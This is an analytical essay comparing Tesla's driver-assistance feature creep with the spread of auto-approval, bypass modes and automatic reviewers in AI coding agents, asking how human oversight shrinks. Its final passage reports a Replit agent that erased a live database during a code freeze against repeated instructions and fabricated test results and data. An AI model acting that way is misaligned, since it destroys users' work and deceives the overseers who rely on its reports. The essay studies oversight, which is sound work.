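# Driver-assistance feature creep and the expanding permissions of AI agents

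## What driver assistance and AI agents ask of the person in charge

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate a car while a person behind the wheel remains the driver. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that can use software tools to run commands, edit files or operate a web browser. Both products initially kept a person closely involved, and their makers have gradually reduced that involvement. Tesla first sold cars that waited for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, and later sold cars that change lanes without it. Coding agents began by suggesting a line or two of code and now carry out whole tasks while the programmer does something else.

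"Feature creep" usually means that a product accumulates functions nobody needed. In automation, it means more narrowly that a system gradually gains permission to do more without asking, through steps that each look small. How closely the creep in cars resembles the creep in agents depends first on the job each product leaves to a person. The two jobs start out quite different, because a driver has to watch, while an agent's user, at least under cautious settings, has to answer questions.

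### The driver's job at Level 2

The vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards. Its *J3016* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, by how the person and the system divide the work. The international edition, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), breaks that work into six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. Choosing the destination is not part of that work.

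At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed for as long as the driver leaves it on, within the conditions its maker designed it for. The driver does the rest of the driving, supervises the system and steps in when necessary, decides when to switch it on or off, and takes over completely as soon as the situation requires it. The system must disengage immediately when the driver requests it.

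Responsibility stays with the driver because a Level 2 system recognises and responds to only some of what happens on the road, and it gives no warning of an event it misses. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee in charge of the scale, said the driver must therefore be ready to take over with or without notice, for example when something falls off the truck ahead. She was speaking of Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, which uses a camera to monitor the driver's face because it cannot guarantee an alert. A Level 3 system performs the entire driving task within its limits, alerts the user to take over when it nears those limits, and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert, so the user may stop watching the road until alerted.

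SAE International describes the levels as "technical rather than legal", so a level defines the driver's role but doesn't settle who pays after a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, describes that role to motorists as "You Drive, You Monitor" and adds that every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the designers intended the system and the person to do, so testing the car's behaviour can't determine it. The level need not change when the car becomes more capable. According to the essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a system can turn at intersections and stop for red lights and still be Level 2, because the level depends on the manufacturer's statement that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. Some suppliers call such systems "Level 2-Plus".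 Wendling rejects the term, arguing that a system that sometimes fails and needs watching is Level 2, however good it is the rest of the time.

The current edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), rewrites the short descriptions but keeps this line in the same place. Level 2 still needs "continual driver supervision", and a driver who neglects to watch still has the role of driver. A carmaker can therefore make the car do much more by itself without changing the driver's formal duty.

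### The agent's cycle and the permission prompt

Agents have no comparable standard or agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and tool use. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to search the web or write to a file. A tool call is model output that names the tool, supplies the details and triggers it to run.

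An AI agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and any available files and earlier results, then produces a tool call, such as one to run a program's tests. The software around the model checks whether the call is allowed and, under a cautious setting, pauses to ask the user. If the user agrees, the software runs the call and returns the output to the model, which reads it and produces the next call. A single request can take dozens of rounds, and the loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the user stops it.

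A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve one specific action before an AI agent carries it out. It typically shows the exact command or the lines the agent would change in a file. The user can answer yes or no, and often some version of "yes, and stop asking about this kind of action". The prompt does not show the action's consequences. For a command to run a script, it shows the script's name, and the user must either open the file to see what it will do or trust it.

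Developers offer several ways to reduce the number of approval questions. Auto-approval is any setting under which actions run without the user confirming each one. One form uses an automatic reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Bypass mode turns off the permission checks altogether. A sandbox limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach, whether or not anyone approves its actions. These limits matter because an agent constantly reads text its user did not write, and that text can contain a prompt injection, which is a set of hidden instructions meant to divert the agent from the user's task.

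The driver's job and the prompted user's job differ most clearly when the person does nothing. A Level 2 car keeps driving while its driver daydreams, at least until its monitoring reacts, whereas an agent that has asked for approval waits for an answer. The two jobs also lead to different lapses. People watching a system that mostly works get worse at noticing rare events, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People who see a long run of harmless prompts learn to approve without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Auto-approval puts the agent's user in something like the driver's position, because the next action goes ahead unless somebody notices a problem and stops it.

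### Five roles for an agent's user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes the closest equivalent to the SAE scale for agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability and from what it calls agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

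Each of their five levels is named after the user's role. To isolate that role, they imagine asking the same model, with the same tools, at each level to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

- **Operator.** The user plans and drives the research. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a report, and executes nothing until the user invokes it or approves.
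- **Collaborator.** User and agent divide the work between them. The user can edit the agent's plan and take over any part of it at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work. The user comments, pauses it or requests changes, but may have no way to take the work over directly.
- **Approver.** The agent chooses its own datasets and turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
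- **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. There is no other control.

The paper does not cite the SAE scale, but its own scale has much in common with it. Both sort systems by what is left for a person to do, and both treat the level as a designer's decision. A developer can keep a highly capable agent at the operator level by making it wait for approval, much as a highly capable car can stay at Level 2. SAE International denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2, and Feng and colleagues likewise deny that more autonomy simply makes a better agent.

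The SAE scale, however, divides up one well-understood task. An agent's task is whatever the user types, so it has no fixed list of parts to divide. Feng and colleagues also take a different approach to checking. They want an outside body to certify an agent's maximum level, using a test in which the agent first runs alone on a set of tasks and then gets increasing help from a user until it reaches a pass mark. This may not measure the right thing. An agent might fail alone because its designers made it stop for permission or because it is not good enough at the task, and their argument depends on keeping design and capability separate.

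A more consequential mismatch is in when the person may look away. An approver may look away until called, and so is closer to a Level 3 user than to a Level 2 driver. SAE reserves Level 3 for systems that can tell when they are reaching their limits and call for help in time. Feng and colleagues list the equivalent ability for agents as an open question, since it may be hard to work out reliably which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An agent needs this ability if it asks only before important actions, but not if it asks before every action.

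### Four questions to put to a product change

Neither scale picks up small steps well. A car can gain new manoeuvres inside Level 2, and a developer can shorten the list of actions that need approval, from every file edit to deletions only, without the user ceasing to be an approver. Four questions catch these smaller moves:

1. Who starts the action?
2. Who must confirm it?
3. Where is the person while it happens?
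4. Which setting is the default, the one people get by doing nothing?

The table applies them to a simple case of each kind. The car example is a Level 2 parking feature described by ISO and SAE International. It controls steering and speed to parallel-park while the driver supervises. In the agent example, adapted from Feng and colleagues' research task, the agent needs to download a dataset, and its developer has set it to ask first.

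| Question | Car parks itself, driver supervising | Agent downloads a dataset, prompts on |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the action? | The driver, by switching the feature on | The agent, in the course of a task the user set |
| Who must confirm it? | Nobody, once it has begun; the driver can stop it at any moment | The user, by answering a permission prompt |
| Where is the person? | In the driver's seat, watching | At the screen, at least when the prompt appears |
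| Which setting is the default? | Off until the driver switches it on | Ask before each download |

Feature creep changes these answers, often one at a time. If an update let the car start parking by itself whenever it passed a free space, the answer to "who starts" would change, but the feature could remain Level 2 as long as the driver supervised. An update might also let the driver supervise from the pavement, roughly as with Tesla's Summon, which moves a car on command from a phone. The feature could still be Level 2, because SAE International includes a remote driver among the possible users of a Level 2 system.

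A user who picks "stop asking about downloads" for an AI agent knowingly gives up a confirmation. If the developer makes that choice the default in the next version, people who never considered it lose the confirmation too.

The question about place should distinguish supervising from a distance from unattended operation, in which nobody is watching in real time. An agent is still attended if someone is following its progress from a phone on the train. The four questions also leave out the stakes. The answers could be the same for downloading a public dataset and deleting a company's customer records, so judging whether a step is reasonable also requires considering what the system can damage.

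### Earlier lessons from cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people and automated systems work together, became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* she drew five lessons from vehicles for AI generally:

- Automation moves human error from the driving to the coding.
- Its failures are hard to predict.
- Statistical guessing is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty (her verdict on the language models of 2023).
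- Models need constant maintenance.
- One stopped car can block a whole street, so regulators have to look at effects on the wider system.

Her point about unpredictable failure is the most directly relevant to supervision, because a supervisor can hardly prepare for a fault that the engineers did not foresee. Her example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints of it in two Tesla models.

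Cummings was comparing cars with chatbots, and her conclusions concern regulation rather than permissions. She also contrasted a language model, which may give you nonsense, with a self-driving car, which can kill you. That contrast was fair for a model that only writes text, but agents have since weakened it. A model that can run commands can also do damage, though the damage is rarely lethal.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita focus on the person instead of the software. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, leads to errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where someone makes a mistake by following the system. An inattentive Level 2 driver fits the description of omission,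 while approving an agent's bad command looks more like commission.

In 2016, shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, the company's then president, Jon McNeill, tried it. He reported in an email that he had grown so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. One anecdote cannot show how common such lapses are, but it suggests that not all of them come from ignorance of the product.

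Kahn and colleagues also note that drivers may learn of a car's new abilities from the written notes in an over-the-air software update, with no training or test afterward. Even the December 2023 recall of two million Teslas, meant to keep drivers engaged, reached owners as an update with a summary they could skip. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding, and they warn that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

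Software updates change agents too, and users already seem unsure of their role. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do.

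## Removing the confirmation step: lane changes and permission prompts

Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot is an unusually clear case of feature creep, because Tesla changed a single requirement and published its evidence for doing so. The feature follows the navigation system's route on highways, changing lanes and taking exits. About five months after launch, Tesla let drivers switch off the requirement to confirm each lane change. Developers of coding agents have since made a similar change to permission prompts, and some have gone further than Tesla did in 2019.

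### Lane changes before and after April 2019

Tesla introduced the feature on 26 October 2018, as Autoblog (2018) reported. The car suggested lane changes to reach an exit or to pass slower traffic, and a setting that ran from "Mild" to "Mad Max" controlled how readily it suggested passing. The driver had to confirm with the turn stalk before the car changed lanes.

Tesla's launch post for Navigate on Autopilot, quoted by Electrek, promised that later versions would let customers "waive the confirmation requirement". Elon Musk said drivers would need to use the turn signal to confirm lane changes for the first couple of million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Pushing Out “Drive On Navigation” Autopilot Feature Tonight* (2018). By 25 March 2019, Tesla had begun to release a version without confirmation, according to FenderBender's *Tesla Starts Rolling Out Navigation* (2019). Electrek's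 *Tesla releases new ‘more seamless’ Navigate on Autopilot feature to wider fleet* reports that an early-access group received it first. On 3 April, Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019) announced the general US release, while other markets had to wait for their regulators' approval.

The owner's manual, Tesla's *Navigate on Autopilot*, describes lane changes with and without driver confirmation. With confirmation on, the default, the car displays a proposed lane change and waits for the driver to signal or pull the stalk. If the driver doesn't respond within three seconds, a chime sounds. If the driver keeps ignoring the suggestion, the car may miss the exit, and the navigation system then reroutes.

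With confirmation off, the car turns on its turn signal, checks for vehicles and objects, and changes lanes. The driver can cancel by moving the turn signal lever or pressing a pop-up on the touchscreen. The car displays a visual alert for the lane change, and the driver can add a chime or, in cars built after August 2017, a steering wheel vibration. The car changes lanes only if it detects hands on the wheel.

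The car used to wait for the driver to approve each lane change, but now it goes ahead unless the driver stops it. If the driver looks at a phone for five seconds, a car that requires confirmation stays in its lane and chimes. Without that requirement, the car may change lanes before the driver looks up, because a hand resting on the wheel satisfies the sensor. A bad lane change can then go ahead just because the driver missed it.

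The veto is also harder to use well than the confirmation. The driver has to notice the alert, check the next lane and react before the car starts to move, and Tesla warns in the manual that lane changes "can occur quickly and suddenly". A driver deciding whether to confirm can take longer, and at worst misses an exit. The legal position and the SAE level are the same for both versions, since the driver had to supervise either way. Drivers who used to flick the stalk without looking lose less, because their confirmation wasn't protecting anyone.

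### What half a million miles can show

To support the release, Tesla said that drivers had covered more than 66 million miles with the feature and that the cars had completed more than 9 million suggested lane changes. However, its testers and early-access drivers had covered only a little over half a million miles with confirmation off. After reviewing cases in which drivers took over, the company reported that "when used properly" the versions with and without confirmation offered "comparable levels of safety".

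Drivers had approved nearly all of those 9 million lane changes, and Tesla did not report how many suggestions they turned down. If drivers had refused one suggestion in twenty because a car was coming up fast behind them, the number of successful lane changes would look just as good. The 66 million miles are decent evidence about how the car performs when a person screens its suggestions, but much weaker evidence about how it performs without that screening.

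Half a million miles is very little driving by the standards of crash statistics. NHTSA's figures for 2018 work out at roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million vehicle miles and 1.13 deaths per 100 million. At those rates, half a million miles would produce about one crash and 0.006 deaths. The expected numbers for Navigate on Autopilot are even lower because it works only on controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than ordinary streets.

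Tesla published no crash count for those miles. Suppose, in its favour, that there were no crashes at all. If crashes occur independently at a rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of seeing none in half a million miles is e^(−0.5*r*). Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record fails to rule out with 95% confidence:

0.5*r* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so *r* ≈ 6 crashes per million miles

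Under the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on a rate after zero events is about three divided by the amount of exposure. A record with no crashes would therefore have been compatible with a crash rate nearly three times the national average.

| | Half a million miles | 66 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes expected at the US average | About 1 | About 140 |
| Deaths expected at the US average | About 0.006 | About 0.75 |
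| Upper limit on the rate after zero events | 6 per million miles | 4.5 per 100 million miles |

Ruling out a crash rate above the average would take about 1.4 million miles without a single crash. Musk's couple of million miles would have been roughly the right amount if drivers had covered them with confirmation off. Ruling out an above-average death rate would take about 265 million miles without a death, so even Tesla's larger total was too small to show whether the death rate with the feature was as low as in ordinary driving.

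Takeovers are more promising evidence than crashes because they happen far more often. The feature had completed about one lane change every seven miles, so half a million miles would include about 68,000 lane changes. That is plenty to compare how often drivers intervened in each version, but Tesla published neither rate and did not define "comparable". A count of takeovers also misses every case in which the driver should have intervened and didn't, a failure that removing confirmation makes easier. The phrase "when used properly" excludes many of the same cases.

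Seven weeks after the release, Consumer Reports published an outside test, *Tesla’s Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019), which judged the new version "far less competent than a human driver". The car cut off other drivers, had trouble anticipating vehicles that approached quickly from behind, and made some passes that broke state law, according to Engadget (2019). Jake Fisher, who directed the magazine's car testing, said in an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald that "you constantly have to be one step ahead of it". Tesla replied that staying in control was the "driver's responsibility".

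Both findings could be true. A road test reveals the kinds of errors a system makes but not its crash rate, and an attentive driver may cancel most of the bad lane changes. But if safety depends on the driver anticipating the car's mistakes, Tesla's evidence needed to cover how well drivers did that once the car had stopped waiting for their confirmation.

### From accepting code to skipping prompts

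Coding assistants started by suggesting lines of code. The programmer accepts or ignores them, and nothing runs. Agents came later, alongside suggestions. GitHub (2025) listed improvements to both agent mode and suggestions in one early-2025 release of Copilot for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor.

Once an assistant can run commands, its developer has to decide when it should ask for permission. The cautious choice is to ask before every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). This was still the default in Anthropic's coding agent in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Even a small job can then require several prompts. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) give the example of asking Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a failing test. Kiro stopped for approval before running the tests, before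 editing the source file and before running the tests again. They write that each question made sense by itself, but the interruptions added up over a longer task.

Most products offer "don't ask again" rules as a first remedy. In Copilot, a user can allow a command once, for the current session, or always. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, always allowing `npm run build`, for example, covers that command with different arguments but doesn't cover unrelated commands.

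Some rules permit much more than they appear to. Python is a programming language, so a user who always allows the `python` command has in practice allowed any program the agent writes in it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. By Anthropic's count, rules that permit any shell command accounted for 5%, and near-equivalent rules for Python and similar interpreters accounted for another 43%. The overall share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic published these figures in a post arguing for replacing the prompts, but they suggest that many users had already given up more confirmations than a count of their prompts would show.

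Bypass modes remove the remaining permission prompts. Anthropic named Claude Code's bypass flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and advised against using it outside isolated environments. By the company's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions still started in bypass mode. Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of interactive command-line sessions in Kiro started with its equivalent, `trust-all-tools`, during one sample week.

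### Automatic reviewers become the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a compromise between constant prompts and no checks. An automatic reviewer examines the agent's actions and allows or blocks them in the user's place, and in the company's own tests it blocked more dangerous commands than people did. Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal way of starting Claude Code in less than five months:

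- **24 March 2026:** Anthropic releases a research preview on the Team plan. Users have to switch it on.
- **18–22 May:** It reaches the Pro plan, as Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) records.
- **10 July:** Anthropic makes it generally available to Claude Code users.
- **14 August:** It becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, a week after the announcement.
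- **28 September:** Terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan and through every provider, unless the user or an administrator has configured another mode. The change appears in the product's changelog, Anthropic (2026).
- **Late October:** Anthropic extends the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team. It had announced this on 22 October for the following week.

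In early July, Anthropic renamed Claude Code's ask-first mode from "default" to "Manual" in the release listed as *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. The mode is no longer the default, but users still select it by writing `default` in their settings files.

Anthropic has restored the confirmation step in one case. On 29 September it also began starting some non-interactive sessions, the kind that scripts launch, in auto mode by default, including those that reach the model through an outside cloud provider. On 16 October it returned such sessions to the ask-first mode unless someone had chosen otherwise. Anthropic did not give a reason in its changelog.

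Amazon has been more cautious with Kiro. On 10 November 2026, after two weeks of internal use, it launched "Approve for me", an option for paying customers that is off by default. The user's existing rules apply first, and a language model then reviews any action they don't cover. It can approve the action, block it or refer it to the user. Users who want no permission prompts can still use `trust-all-tools`.

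The other large products differ mainly in their default settings for new users. The table is based on each developer's documentation. Microsoft's covers Copilot in VS Code.

| Product | What a new user gets | Automatic reviewer | Mode without approval checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Auto mode, in terminal and VS Code sessions | The default | `bypassPermissions` |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Free action inside a sandbox, prompts at its edge | Optional: Auto-review | Full access |
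| Cursor | Auto-review | The default | Run Everything |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions | Optional: Assisted permissions | Allow all |
| Kiro (Amazon) | Prompts before many actions | Optional: Approve for me | `trust-all-tools` |

Codex shows that an agent can ask few questions even without a second agent to review them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default reads files, edits them and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, while a sandbox keeps it off the network and prevents it from writing elsewhere. It asks the user when it wants to cross that boundary. If the user turns on Auto-review, those questions go to a second agent instead. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that Auto-review "expands what Codex can do without human intervention".

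Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has moved furthest from permission prompts. The changelog in Cursor's *Run Modes* shows that the company deprecated "Ask Every Time" and closed it to new users on 22 May 2026. A week later it released Auto-review as the recommended default. New users who want a prompt before each action have to choose Allowlist mode and leave the list empty. Even in Auto-review, separate protections can stop the agent from deleting files or using the browser without approval.

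Copilot still starts with manual permissions, although common read-only commands run without a prompt. On 9 March 2026, VS Code added a menu for choosing the permission level, with default approvals, a bypass level and a preview of Autopilot (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). In Autopilot, agents "approve their own actions" and work until the task is complete (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft has since added Assisted permissions, in which a model evaluates each call and refers any it does not approve to the user.

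Copilot sessions in a worktree, a separate working copy of a project, always use Allow all. This is a less visible route to full auto-approval, because a user who picks a worktree to keep experimental changes apart also gives up the prompts. GitHub lets an organisation's administrators limit some of these choices by setting the default mode and disabling the bypass and assisted levels.

### Why a new default is a bigger step than a new option

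The table below puts the four questions from the previous section to each step.

| Step | Who starts the action? | Who must confirm it? | Where is the person? | Which setting is the default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, October 2018 | The car, by suggesting it | The driver | In the driver's seat, hands on the wheel | Confirmation on |
| Lane changes with confirmation off, April 2019 | The car | Nobody; the driver can cancel | In the driver's seat, hands on the wheel | Confirmation on |
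| Code suggestions | The assistant, by proposing text | The programmer, by accepting it | At the keyboard | Nothing changes until the programmer accepts |
| A prompt per action | The agent | The user | At the screen when a prompt appears | Ask |
| "Don't ask again" rule | The agent | Nobody, for actions under the rule | Free to leave until the next prompt | Ask, until the user adds a rule |
| Bypass mode | The agent | Nobody | Free to leave | Off |
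| Automatic reviewer as an option | The agent | A second model, for actions it reviews | Free to leave unless the reviewer refers a question | Ask |
| Automatic reviewer as the default | The agent | A second model, for actions it reviews | Free to leave unless the reviewer refers a question | Automatic review |

Tesla's 2019 change and Anthropic's auto mode both remove the need for a person's approval. The Tesla driver stays in the seat and gets an alert before each lane change. A Claude Code user can interrupt the agent, but gets no warning before each action and doesn't have to be present. The agent's actions do get a second check, whereas Tesla described no separate system to review lane changes in the driver's place.

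The two automatic-reviewer rows differ only in the last column, which determines whom the change affects. To use an option, people have to find the setting and, for Copilot's Assisted permissions, accept a warning the first time, whereas a new default affects everyone who does nothing. When Anthropic changed the default in August, people who had never chosen a starting mode got a notice, and their new sessions opened in auto mode. This group included anyone who read every prompt and had never needed to open the settings. People who had chosen another mode were asked at most once whether to switch, and a default that a Team administrator had set stayed in force.

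Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", but a default that suits the average user can still be worse for a careful one. The new default adds a check for some other users, because auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands. If a user wrote such a rule and forgot it, commands that used to run without review are now reviewed.

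A default also affects what users have to remember. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. Under the old default, the prompts appeared automatically. Now a user has to know about the advice and switch modes before starting that kind of work. With Navigate on Autopilot, a driver who knew nothing about the 2019 update still had to confirm every lane change unless someone had turned the requirement off in a menu. Although a mistake on a highway can kill, Tesla's change was the smaller one by this measure.

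A single dialog box can blur the line between an option and a default. In a complaint on Cursor's forum, *Run mode not respected*, a user objected to an "Enable Auto-review" box that was already ticked on the card for approving a command. Clicking Run without clearing the box approved that command and also changed the mode for all later work, even if the user had deliberately chosen Allowlist. An apparent Cursor staff member conceded in a reply that the design "isn't clear enough on consent" and advised clearing the box before clicking Run, which works only if the user is still reading the prompts.

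## Acting with nobody at the controls: Summon and unattended agents

A Tesla driver who has switched off lane-change confirmation still sits within reach of the wheel and the brake. A Summon user stands outside with a phone while the empty car pulls out of its space and drives over. Users of AI agents have also begun leaving them to work in a background window, on a timer or overnight. They don't have to watch the agent as it works, whereas a Summon user must keep watching the car and hold a thumb on a button.

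### How Summon works

Tesla launched Smart Summon in September 2019. In *Introducing Software Version 10.0* (2019), the company suggested it for people who had an overflowing shopping cart or a fussy child, or who didn't want to walk to the car in the rain. Tesla also said that users remained responsible for the car and had to monitor it and its surroundings at all times.

The user opens Tesla's app, picks a destination (the phone's location or a pin on a map), then presses and holds a button. The car leaves its space and drives slowly to the destination, steering around obstacles. When the user lets go of the button, the car stops after a slight delay. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, because the machine runs only while somebody holds it. The car also stops if the phone goes to sleep or loses its connection.

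In 2024 Tesla replaced the feature with Actually Smart Summon, which goes much farther. The table compares the two Tesla owner's manuals, *Smart Summon* and *Summon*.

| | Smart Summon | Actually Smart Summon |
|---|---|---|
| Phone's distance from the car | Up to 65 m | Up to 85 m to start; the car pauses beyond 100 m |
| Longest session | 145 m of travel | 475 m of travel or 7.5 minutes |
| Line of sight while the car moves | Required | "Recommended" |
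| Role of the app | No need to look at it | Shows live video from the car |
| Way to stop the car | Release the button | Release the button |

A session can now cover more than three times the distance. Tesla has also loosened its rule about watching the car, though not consistently. It still requires a clear line of sight before the car sets off and continual monitoring while it moves, but it only recommends a direct view during the move. A user could reasonably take that as permission to supervise partly by camera.

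Tesla intends both versions for car parks and driveways on private property, and it disables the newer one on public roads. The manual gives no general top speed, only a limit of 3 mph (5 km/h) on steeper slopes and when the car is more than 85 metres from the phone. Even at that speed, a car covers 1.3 metres a second. If the user takes a second to notice a bollard and the car takes another half-second to respond, it will have rolled two metres, more than the gap between most parked cars.

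### The NHTSA investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE24033 on 6 January 2025. The agency had one complaint of a crash with Actually Smart Summon, at least three media reports of similar crashes, and 12 complaints about the older version. In *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), it wrote that it knew of multiple alleged crashes in which the user had too little time to react. It planned to examine delays in the app's connection because they lengthen the stopping distance.

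Tesla had not reported any Summon crashes under a federal order that covers driver-assistance crashes on publicly accessible roads. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla feature that allows drivers to summon parked cars using their phones*, described this as an alleged compliance failure. The crashes may also have gone unreported because they happened on private property, where Tesla intends the feature to be used. NHTSA didn't return to the matter in its closing summary.

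NHTSA closed its investigation of an estimated 2,585,000 cars on 3 April 2026. Its *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, with no injuries or deaths. The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, typically early in a session, when the app did not give the user a full view around the car.

In two of the crashes, both in snowy car parks, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The software failed to detect the blockage, and the cars drove into unoccupied parked vehicles. The app's video showed that the camera was obstructed, but neither user stopped the car. In another incident, a car drove into a gate arm at a garage exit, and the user did not stop it.

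NHTSA doesn't explain why these users kept holding the button. They may have been looking at the car and not the phone, as Tesla had advised for the older version, or they may have trusted the car to handle the situation. The video link and the stop button did not prevent the crashes. A dead man's switch detects a thumb on the button, just as the wheel sensor in Navigate on Autopilot detects a hand on the wheel, but neither detects whether the person is paying attention.

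Tesla sent out six software updates during the investigation. Four, in January 2025, improved the detection of blocked cameras. One in February improved the response to moving gates, and one in November added object detections from a separate neural network. As NHTSA describes them, all six improved the car's perception, and none shortened the delay after the user releases the button or changed what the user has to do.

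NHTSA closed the case because the incidents were minor and rare, occurring in "a fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions. If "millions" means at least two million, 159 incidents is fewer than one in 12,000 sessions. Tesla supplied 142 of the incidents, and the other 17 came from owners' complaints to NHTSA. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because an owner who scrapes a bollard may never report it. NHTSA said that closing the case "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", and it reserved the right to take further action.

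### Watching an agent from a distance, or not at all

Some users supervise an agent from a distance, much as a Summon user supervises the car, and others leave it unwatched. Product descriptions often use words like "background" and "autonomous" for both situations.

Some of the most detailed accounts of unattended work come from Anthropic, which sells the agent and chose which customers to feature. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually keeps three or four Claude Code sessions going at once and checks on them when necessary. He started one agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests (proposed code changes) ready for him in the morning. At the software company Gusto, unattended jobs compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira.

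Zhou's team gives its overnight agents tasks with a measurable score, so an agent can tell whether its latest attempt helped. A person can review the proposed code the next day. That review can catch problems in the code, but it comes too late to stop anything the agent did while working, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

Scheduled tasks run hours or days after the user gives the instruction. Anthropic added them in February 2026 to Cowork, its agent for general office work. Willison (2026) noted that they ran only while the computer was awake and the desktop app was open. If the computer was asleep at the scheduled time, Cowork ran the task automatically when the computer woke. A user who scheduled a task for the early morning might therefore start it by opening a laptop in a meeting.

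Scripts can also launch agents in non-interactive sessions, which have no user interface. A permission prompt is useless there unless the script passes it on to someone, so whoever writes the script has to set the agent's permissions beforehand.

Approval by phone still requires a person to review actions, but that person can be elsewhere. Zhou built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to the messaging service Slack, where a human could review them from a phone. Zhou abandoned the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode.

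Desktop control extends this beyond code. On 19 November 2026 Google added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presented the feature as help with repetitive tasks. Gemini can click, type, navigate menus and fill in forms (Deccan Chronicle, *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf*, 2026). *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) describes how it works in a separate background window with a live preview. The user can pause or stop it at any time, and it asks for confirmation before sensitive operations. The preview lets the user watch, but the background window is mainly useful to someone who wants to do something else.

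The table sorts these arrangements by how much the person sees and what happens when their attention lapses.

| Arrangement | Is somebody watching? | If the person's attention lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Summon | Yes, as a condition of use | The car keeps moving while the thumb stays on the button |
| Approval by phone | Only when a question arrives | The agent waits for an answer |
| Desktop control with a live preview | Perhaps | The agent continues until it reaches an action that needs confirmation |
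| Several sessions at once | Usually one session at a time | The other sessions continue |
| Overnight, scheduled or scripted run | No | The agent continues until it finishes or something blocks it |

Approval by phone covers only the actions that the system asks about. In Zhou's prototype, the small model decided which actions needed approval, so if it misjudged a dangerous action as routine, nobody would be asked about it.

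Anthropic's customers supervise some of their agents' work. When an agent reviews a colleague's code, Zhou reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks every tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Both decide how closely to supervise an agent based on what it could damage, which they can judge only if they know what it can access.

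### Three agents that deleted the wrong data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online development platform. The agent was working on the development version of the app but could also change the live database. After nine days Lemkin told it to freeze the code, and it then erased the app's database of business contacts. Lemkin discovered this when he returned to the project, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that he had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and that it had also fabricated test results and data.

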